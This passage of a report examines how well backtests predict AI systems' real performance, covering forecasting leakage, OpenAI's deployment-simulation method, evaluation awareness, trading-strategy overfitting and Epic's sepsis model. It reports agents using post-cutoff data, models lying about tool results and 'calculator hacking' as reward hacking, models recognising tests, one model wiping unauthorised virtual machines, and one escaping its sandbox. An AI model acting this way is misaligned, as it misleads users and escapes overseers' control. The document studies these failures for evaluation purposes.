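On the questions after the cutoff, the models could not have learned the outcomes in training, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the 16.7% to 18.5% leakage to pages that slipped through the date filter. On the earlier questions, the checker removed most of the leakage and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points compared with search alone. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from leakage. The method's main weakness is that it examines only what the model writes, so a forecast based on a memorized outcome gets a leakage rate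 of zero if the model justifies it with older facts.

A company might also ask an AI agent to build the backtest, and the agent can introduce leakage while gathering data. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in 120 sessions. In each session, a language model played an investor with a trading strategy in mind. The agent had to ask about the strategy, find data on the web, use nothing from after a given date and deliver a backtest. Programs then checked the files.

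Agents kept their data within the date limit in only 55 of the 120 sessions, and placed every trade after the signal that triggered it in 63. These counts are harsh on the agents, because sessions that delivered nothing checkable also failed, and 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit. The 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor are better evidence. In 15 of them, the agent had used later data or placed a trade before its signal. A manager who asks an agent to backtest a rule for holding invoices could likewise receive a tidy report based on today's supplier records.

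### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to tell the model to answer as if today were the date of the case. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model picks a value from a short list and says whether it already knew the outcome or is predicting it. The accuracy scores leave out figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's, so guessing scores about 27%.

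Without a date instruction, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 39% of the time and was right on 76% of the facts. When told to answer as of the end of the previous month, it claimed to know the outcome only 1% of the time but was still right on 75% of the facts. For example, it gave Intel's exact closing price for January 2021, $55.51, as a prediction of an unknown outcome. The instruction is easy to add, but it changed how the model described its answers without removing the leaked knowledge.

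Dropping the cases a model claims to know doesn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact, it was still right 75% of the time for facts from before its knowledge cutoff and 33% of the time for later ones. Recognising a value on a list is easier than recalling it unprompted, so these figures may overstate how much memory helps in an ordinary forecast.

Testers can also hide names and dates so that the model can't connect a case with what it remembers. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) similarly disguise the inputs to a system of 44 agents that chooses investments, to keep the agents' judgements tied to the evidence provided. They publish no measurement of the effect, and they still conclude that such systems "cannot be cleanly backtested". Kong and colleagues suggest that testers check for memory by replacing a company's name with another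 and leaving everything else the same. If the answer includes facts about a particular company that aren't in the documents, the model is relying on memory.

Hiding details also removes information that the agent should use. An agent can't spot a duplicate invoice without knowing which supplier sent it and when. Testers can keep duplicates visible by replacing each supplier's name with a fixed code and shifting all dates by the same number of days. But the agent then can't look up the supplier in a public register, and it may still recognize a famous case from an unusual amount or event.

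Training a model only on text from before the date of the case ensures that it hasn't seen the outcome. So far, these point-in-time models are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The models scored between 25% and 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, which is close to guessing even on the earlier facts. A backtest that covers many years also needs a separate model for each date. The main drawback is that a company using a point-in-time model tests a different model from the one it plans to use.

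*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains an existing model to reason without facts from after the date of the case. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer cites a later fact, the whole group earns rewards only for citing fewer such facts. The model earns rewards for accuracy only when none of the answers cites one. This is meant to stop the model from using a few later facts to improve its score.

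The researchers trained two Qwen models on each of three tasks: ranking stocks, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court rulings. With an instruction alone, between 2.1% and 12.7% of claims used information from after the date of the case. Training reduced this to between 0.6% and 3.7%, and took about six hours for each model on each task. The method needs a model with open weights, training cases with reliable dates, and another model to check the claims.

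It is less clear that the training removes the influence of later facts. The leakage rate again counts only the claims that the model cites, and FinDendro shows how much a model can have memorized without stating it. On the share-ranking task, where random ranking scores about 0.5, the newer Qwen model scored 0.630 after training. The untrained version scored 0.497 on rankings that were determined after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence of real forecasting skill. But the 0.630 score came from the six months in which the COVID-19 pandemic began, which the model's training text surely describes at length. A model that has memorized which company did best could cite that company's low debt in 2019 and pass the date check.

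Testing only on events after the cutoff is the most reliable way to exclude outcomes learned in training, though the system may still find later pages through search. The method also depends on an accurate cutoff date. In the FinDendro tests, GPT-5's knowledge ended at OpenAI's stated cutoff, but that of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B ended in mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. When a model's knowledge ends early, testers only lose cases they could have used. Kong and colleagues warn that some models have produced details of events after their stated cutoffs, so testers should leave a margin after the stated date.

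The main drawback is the time this takes. If the company receives 500 invoices a month and 0.6% of them are bad, it will need four months to collect another 2,000 invoices, about 12 of them bad, and auditors must then check them all. The agent may also score a little better on those months than it does a year later, because those months are closer to the model's training cutoff. When the developer releases a new model trained on more recent text, the four months may fall before its cutoff, in which case the company has to start collecting again.

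## Does replaying past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Collecting new cases takes months, and a developer about to release a model usually has only old ones. OpenAI therefore replays recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model and counts how often its replies break a rule. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation and compare its forecasts with what the models did after release. OpenAI had published an earlier version of this research in December 2025. According to the company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the earlier version could predict whether a violation rate would rise very sharply.

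The testers don't need reference answers, because a grader can usually tell from the conversation whether a reply is abusive or dishonest. Before changing the model behind its agent, the company in the invoice example could similarly replay old invoices and count how often the new model claims to have read a delivery note it never opened.

### The five steps

The testers first draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the testers' list. The testers add any important ones, finalise the grading instructions for each kind on the list and count how often it occurs. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate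 the forecasts were.

For a new model $X$, an old model $Y$ and a kind of misbehaviour $c$, the simulated rate $r_c(X \to Y)$ forecasts the real rate $r_c(X)$. The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They used a grader built on GPT-5 to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine mostly concern misalignment (behaviour that goes against what users or developers want), such as lying about what a tool returned. All 20 are rare, with GPT-5.4's real rates ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

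The sample leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The results may therefore not apply to a company that gives its agent invoices as documents.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers make it by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both partly cancel out. They then compare the result with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

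Both methods applied in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). In the five cases where only one method was right, it was the simulation.

Three of those five cases concern extremist content. No model failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the hard prompts 9. The simulation seems better at spotting large changes, but the evidence comes from only a few cases.

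### Forecasting the rates

A simulated rate is also a direct forecast of how often users will encounter the problem. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

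Across 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

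Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had committed themselves to a test against this assumption. If graders find a misbehaviour in $K$ of $N$ real replies, a forecast rate of $p$ receives the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower loss means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would look at least this good by chance about two times in three. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

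Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how this came about. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, an increase that the assumption of unchanged rates missed. Its error on fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the real rate, offset about as much as it had gained. This loss function gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so that error added more to the loss than the much larger one on calculator hacking.

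In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but acts as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing the intended work. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become less common in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21.

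OpenAI's shorter account emphasises the misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change for 8 of these 11, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Focusing on these 11 also favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them.

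The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better. Comparing the forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change gave p-values of 0.64 for the first set, 0.20 for the second and 0.66 after the corrections.

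The final p-value was 0.047 against rates estimated from the hard prompts. Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Their openness makes the study more credible, but the case for accurate rate forecasts remains weak.

### Tracing the errors

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if a search tool returns different pages. It can also go wrong because people ask the new model for different things. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, once these existed. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

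$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in where the conversations came from. The second compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so it measures the error from the environment. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if older conversations halve the estimate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by accident.

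The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was simulation software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed this. The rest of the error could shrink if testers used only the latest conversations, though traffic also changes over time.

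Testers can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this in July 2026 while preparing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance. The invoice company could run the same check by replaying last month's invoices with its current agent and comparing the resulting rates with last month's real rates.

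The third step, the search for unlisted misbehaviour, is harder to evaluate because Williams and colleagues know of only one new form of misalignment in these conversations, calculator hacking. They found that their audit would have exposed it before GPT-5.1's release, but the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

In its work on GPT-5.5, OpenAI got a less reassuring result with a related monitor, which grades coding agents' actions by severity from 0 to 4. The company removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and ran it on cases of that kind that had been graded 3. The monitor still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly look at cases graded 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of these if the behaviour had really been new.

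### Can the model recognise the test?

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and then behave differently with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can grow without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training, even though that part contained no alignment tests.

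Evaluation awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found more of it than in the previous model. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Replayed conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by showing separate copies of the model complete conversations or task records and asking whether each was a test or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests. They also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often ones in which a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

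The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In two groups of alignment tests, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, a broader measure that includes any reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or monitored, appeared in 62% and 76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

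The gap between the traditional and new tests is large, but the traditional ones in this comparison were easy to recognize as tests. They included exam questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py, and the detectors relied heavily on such cues. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its own traditional tests also come from real conversations and don't have this problem. The comparison also left out the hard prompts, which the forecasting study used as the alternative to replay.

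The model may still be able to tell real conversations from simulated ones, even though the rates were similar for both. The detectors judged each conversation separately instead of picking the real one from a pair. Searching the chain of thought also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

### Imitating tools for coding agents

When an agent's past session is replayed with a new model, the record has no tool response for a request that the old model never made. Using live tools instead could let the new model cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model is given the original session, so it returns the recorded result when the new agent makes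 the same request and a plausible variation when the request is similar. It can also run commands that need no outside connection on a copy of the code from the time of the session. For other requests, it can look up tool responses from other sessions or read from network services without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions that began the same way, one with a real ending and one with a simulated ending, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it.

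That is close to the ideal, but it applies to only one judge. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also used that model as the judge, and the judge picked the simulated session only 42% of the time. Because both the judge and the model under test had changed, the drop could mean that the judge was better at spotting simulations, that the simulation was less realistic, or both.

Realistic tools are useful only if they lead to realistic behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones. A simulation then suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it wiped three others. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' sessions showed an increase of similar size. This supports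 the method, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction didn't rely only on an older model's records.

### Repeating the test on public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Volunteers contributed the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

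The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three. In the main study, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. That is useful for a free dataset, but the size of the errors varied widely. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

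The method did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that matter most for agents, such as lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. They presumably calculated the two averages differently. Either way, old and mostly short chats are a poor basis for judging agents that carry out tasks such as paying invoices.

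Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 read each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the WildChat ranking almost matched the Petri ranking. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

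### How much independent evidence is there?

The same concern applies to the whole study, because OpenAI researchers tested an OpenAI method on OpenAI models, using the company's own graders and private records. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication, and none could repeat the main test without those records.

Using the same graders before and after the release makes the comparison fair but hides some errors. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half what they should be, so the forecast will still look accurate. Several kinds of misalignment are visible only in the chain of thought, so the method will work less well if future models' chains of thought reveal less.

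The final step, checking forecasts after release, failed for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published simulated rates for the model in April 2026 and called the method "still experimental". By July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the model's real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 is the only release in the study with forecasts fixed before the researchers saw the results.

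OpenAI nevertheless uses the method to support claims about newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. The method is better suited to comparing two models in simulation, as here, but the result still needs checking against real use.

Because the simulation can't cover everything, Williams and colleagues present it as an addition to tests that try to provoke failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, however harmful. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities, or how the model will use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use,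 it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a kind of failure that the company's existing tests had missed.

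## Do systems that do well on past data go on to do well in use?

OpenAI committed to its forecasts in advance for only one release, so we can learn little from them about how often systems that test well also do well in use. Finance and medicine have longer records, which include many systems that did much worse in use than on past data. Sometimes the cases had changed, but often the test score was already too high when the developers chose which version to release.

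### The best of many versions

Suppose the invoice developers try 100 versions of the agent's instructions on the same 2,000 invoices and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose also that all 100 are equally good, and each would get 98% right in the long run. Their scores will still differ by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times0.02}{2000}}\approx0.0031$$

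or 0.31 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, or 0.8 points. The winner will score about 98.8% in the backtest and 98% on new invoices. This is overfitting by selection, and it happens even if every single test was fair.

The real figure is smaller because all the versions are tested on the same invoices. Most of them will fail on an unreadable scan, and an easy batch will raise all their scores together. Only the luck that differs between versions helps decide which one wins. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.75}$, or one half, which reduces it to about 0.4 points.

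Picking the best version inflates sensitivity more, because sensitivity is measured on only 12 bad invoices. Suppose ten versions each catch 75% of bad invoices in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will catch about 11 of the 12 on average. The team would then report a sensitivity of about 92% for an agent whose long-run sensitivity is 75%.

Picking the top scorer still makes sense, because it is probably one of the better versions if the versions differ in quality, but its winning score is a poor forecast of how well it will do in use.

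### Corrections from finance

Investors have this problem on a much larger scale. Bailey, Ger and colleagues point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily try millions of variations of a trading strategy and pick the one that did best on past data. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return minus that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a high score is easy to reach after trying relatively few variations, and adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried.

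The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for the number of attempts. It first estimates the score that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach by luck:

$$SR_0=\sigma\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts, $\gamma$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 100 attempts the bracket comes to about 2.5, the same figure as for the invoice agents. The second step compares the observed ratio $SR$ with this benchmark:

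$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{SR-SR_0}{s}\right)$$

The standard error $s$ is larger for short records and for returns with occasional heavy losses. The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that the strategy did better than luck alone would explain.

For example, suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with a standard error of about 0.45. If this was the only strategy anyone tried, the benchmark is zero and the confidence is above 99.9%. If it was the best of 100 independent attempts, the benchmark is about 1.13 and the confidence drops to about 80%. The calculation depends on an accurate count of attempts, so a team has to log every version it tries, including those it abandons after a few minutes.

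A second correction, the probability of backtest overfitting, requires the results of every version but no formula for the effect of luck. Testers divide the history into an even number of blocks, such as 16. They pick the version that does best on half of the blocks, find its rank on the other half, and repeat this for every possible split, of which there are 12,870 with 16 blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen version ranks in the bottom half on the other blocks. If all the versions are equally good, it will be about 50%.

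This method suits the invoice agent because it works with any score, including accuracy. The developers could use calendar weeks as blocks, which would keep most invoices from one fraud in the same block. But a low probability shows only that the same version keeps scoring best on these past cases. It can't reveal a fault that affects every block, such as leakage.

### What happened to trading strategies after their backtests

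*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading algorithms written by users of Quantopian, a website that recorded how many backtests each user ran. The researchers ran every algorithm on at least six months of market data from after it was finished. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Later performance also fell further short of the backtest when the user had run more backtests, as would be expected from overfitting by selection.

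The link is so weak partly because six months is a short time in a market. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.4, enough to hide most real differences between strategies. The people who ran the most backtests may also have started with the weakest ideas. Still, the backtests contained some useful information. Their volatility predicted later results better than their Sharpe ratio did, and a machine learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation in later results.

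Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and the live period. Banks presumably promote the strategies with the best backtests, so we would expect some fall even for strategies with real merit.

### Language models as traders

Developers of trading agents can easily try hundreds of versions by varying the instructions, the model, the number of agents, the length of their memory and the rounds of debate between them. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reviews a retest of an agent called FinMem by other researchers. FinMem's developers had reported a 23% gain from trading Microsoft shares, but it lost 22% in the retest, which included trading costs and covered a slightly different, equally defensible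 period.

Nguyen and Pham consider this consistent with overfitting. Costs could also explain much of it, since Nguyen and Pham estimate that they lower the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. A few months of trading in one company's shares is also little evidence for either result.

StockBench, a test built to avoid memorised outcomes, uses share prices of large American companies from March to July 2025. According to Nguyen and Pham, most of the agents did no better than an investor who bought the shares and held them. This is a fairer test than most, but it covers only a few months in one market, and developers have since replaced the models of that time. It is also a backtest, so an agent's orders can't move the price.

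Evidence from live trading is scarcer. QuantAgents, a system of several cooperating agents, had a reported Sharpe ratio of 3.11 on American technology shares from 2021 to 2023, and 1.76 to 2.02 in live trading from late 2024 to early 2025. The live result is much lower, though still very good. But the live trading took place in mainland China and Hong Kong, so the effect of any overfitting can't be separated from the effect of changing markets. Both figures also come from the system's developers.

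Many developers don't report enough for anyone to judge. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems that had some test of their trades. Developers reported splitting their data by time for only 50 of these systems, and reported trading costs for 47. Nguyen and Pham's five standards also include testing in both rising and falling markets. None of the eight systems whose results they tabulate met more than two of the five. One of the eight, TradingAgents, reported Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 from three months in which the shares it traded were rising.

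### The Epic Sepsis Model

The gap between test and use is easier to see in hospitals, because independent researchers have repeatedly checked the same product, a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. The model comes from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, and it updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

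Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

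Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. An early warning is meant to help patients whose sepsis doctors have not treated in time, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all sepsis cases.

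Before the study appeared, Michigan had already had to pause the alerts once, in April 2020, because nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some rise was expected, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Staff still had more alerts to deal with during a pandemic, an increase that nobody could have foreseen from records that ended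 in 2015.

### Why Michigan's figure was lower

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and so counted different patients as having it. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. The Michigan team used the criteria that US health authorities use for monitoring, along with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

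They also disagreed about when sepsis began. Epic counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could score well by using signs that a doctor already suspected an infection. This resembles leakage, except that the information is also available in real use, though too late to help.

A later study shows how much timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adults at the same hospital. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis higher than those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor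 had ordered a blood culture. The hospital, model and patients were the same, so timing alone explains the fall from 87% to 62%, which is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

The model's performance also depends on the hospital. A later test of the same version at four health systems used the same definition of sepsis and the same timing rule for all of them, and the AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model does worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Large university hospitals such as Michigan's tend to fit this description.

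These effects overlap, so adding them up wouldn't explain the gap exactly. To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to score Michigan's patients by both Epic's original definition and their own, using the same timing rule.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms and that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. They also ran the old version on the same patients, which is where the range of 0.65 to 0.84 comes from.

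| AUC | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the test supported the developer's figures. Each hospital had adjusted the model to its own patients beforehand, which removes much of the problem of moving a model to a new hospital. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

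One weakness of the test is that staff were already receiving the new version's alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which could make the model's prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, which suggests the effect was small.

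The alerts were also not easy to use, even with a good AUC. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

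### Deciding without acting

Shadow running avoids the problem of alerts that affect the outcome, because nobody acts on the system's decisions. Hospitals call this silent mode.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a silent run of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston, which had not adjusted it to their own patients. From August to October 2024, the model scored patients in 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. It did well when judged by stay, with an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. But the AUC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when the evaluation counted each prediction as staff would have received it.

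The first figure overstates how well the system performs because of how researchers usually calculate it. For a patient who develops sepsis, they take the highest score from the eight hours before it began and ignore any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they take the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for false alarms.

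The second figure may understate the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model's higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis occurs, did not improve the result. Wong and colleagues also evaluated single predictions, over a 12-hour period, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with the adjusted model.

The silent run also let the researchers test a common remedy for too many alerts without affecting anyone's care. They muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

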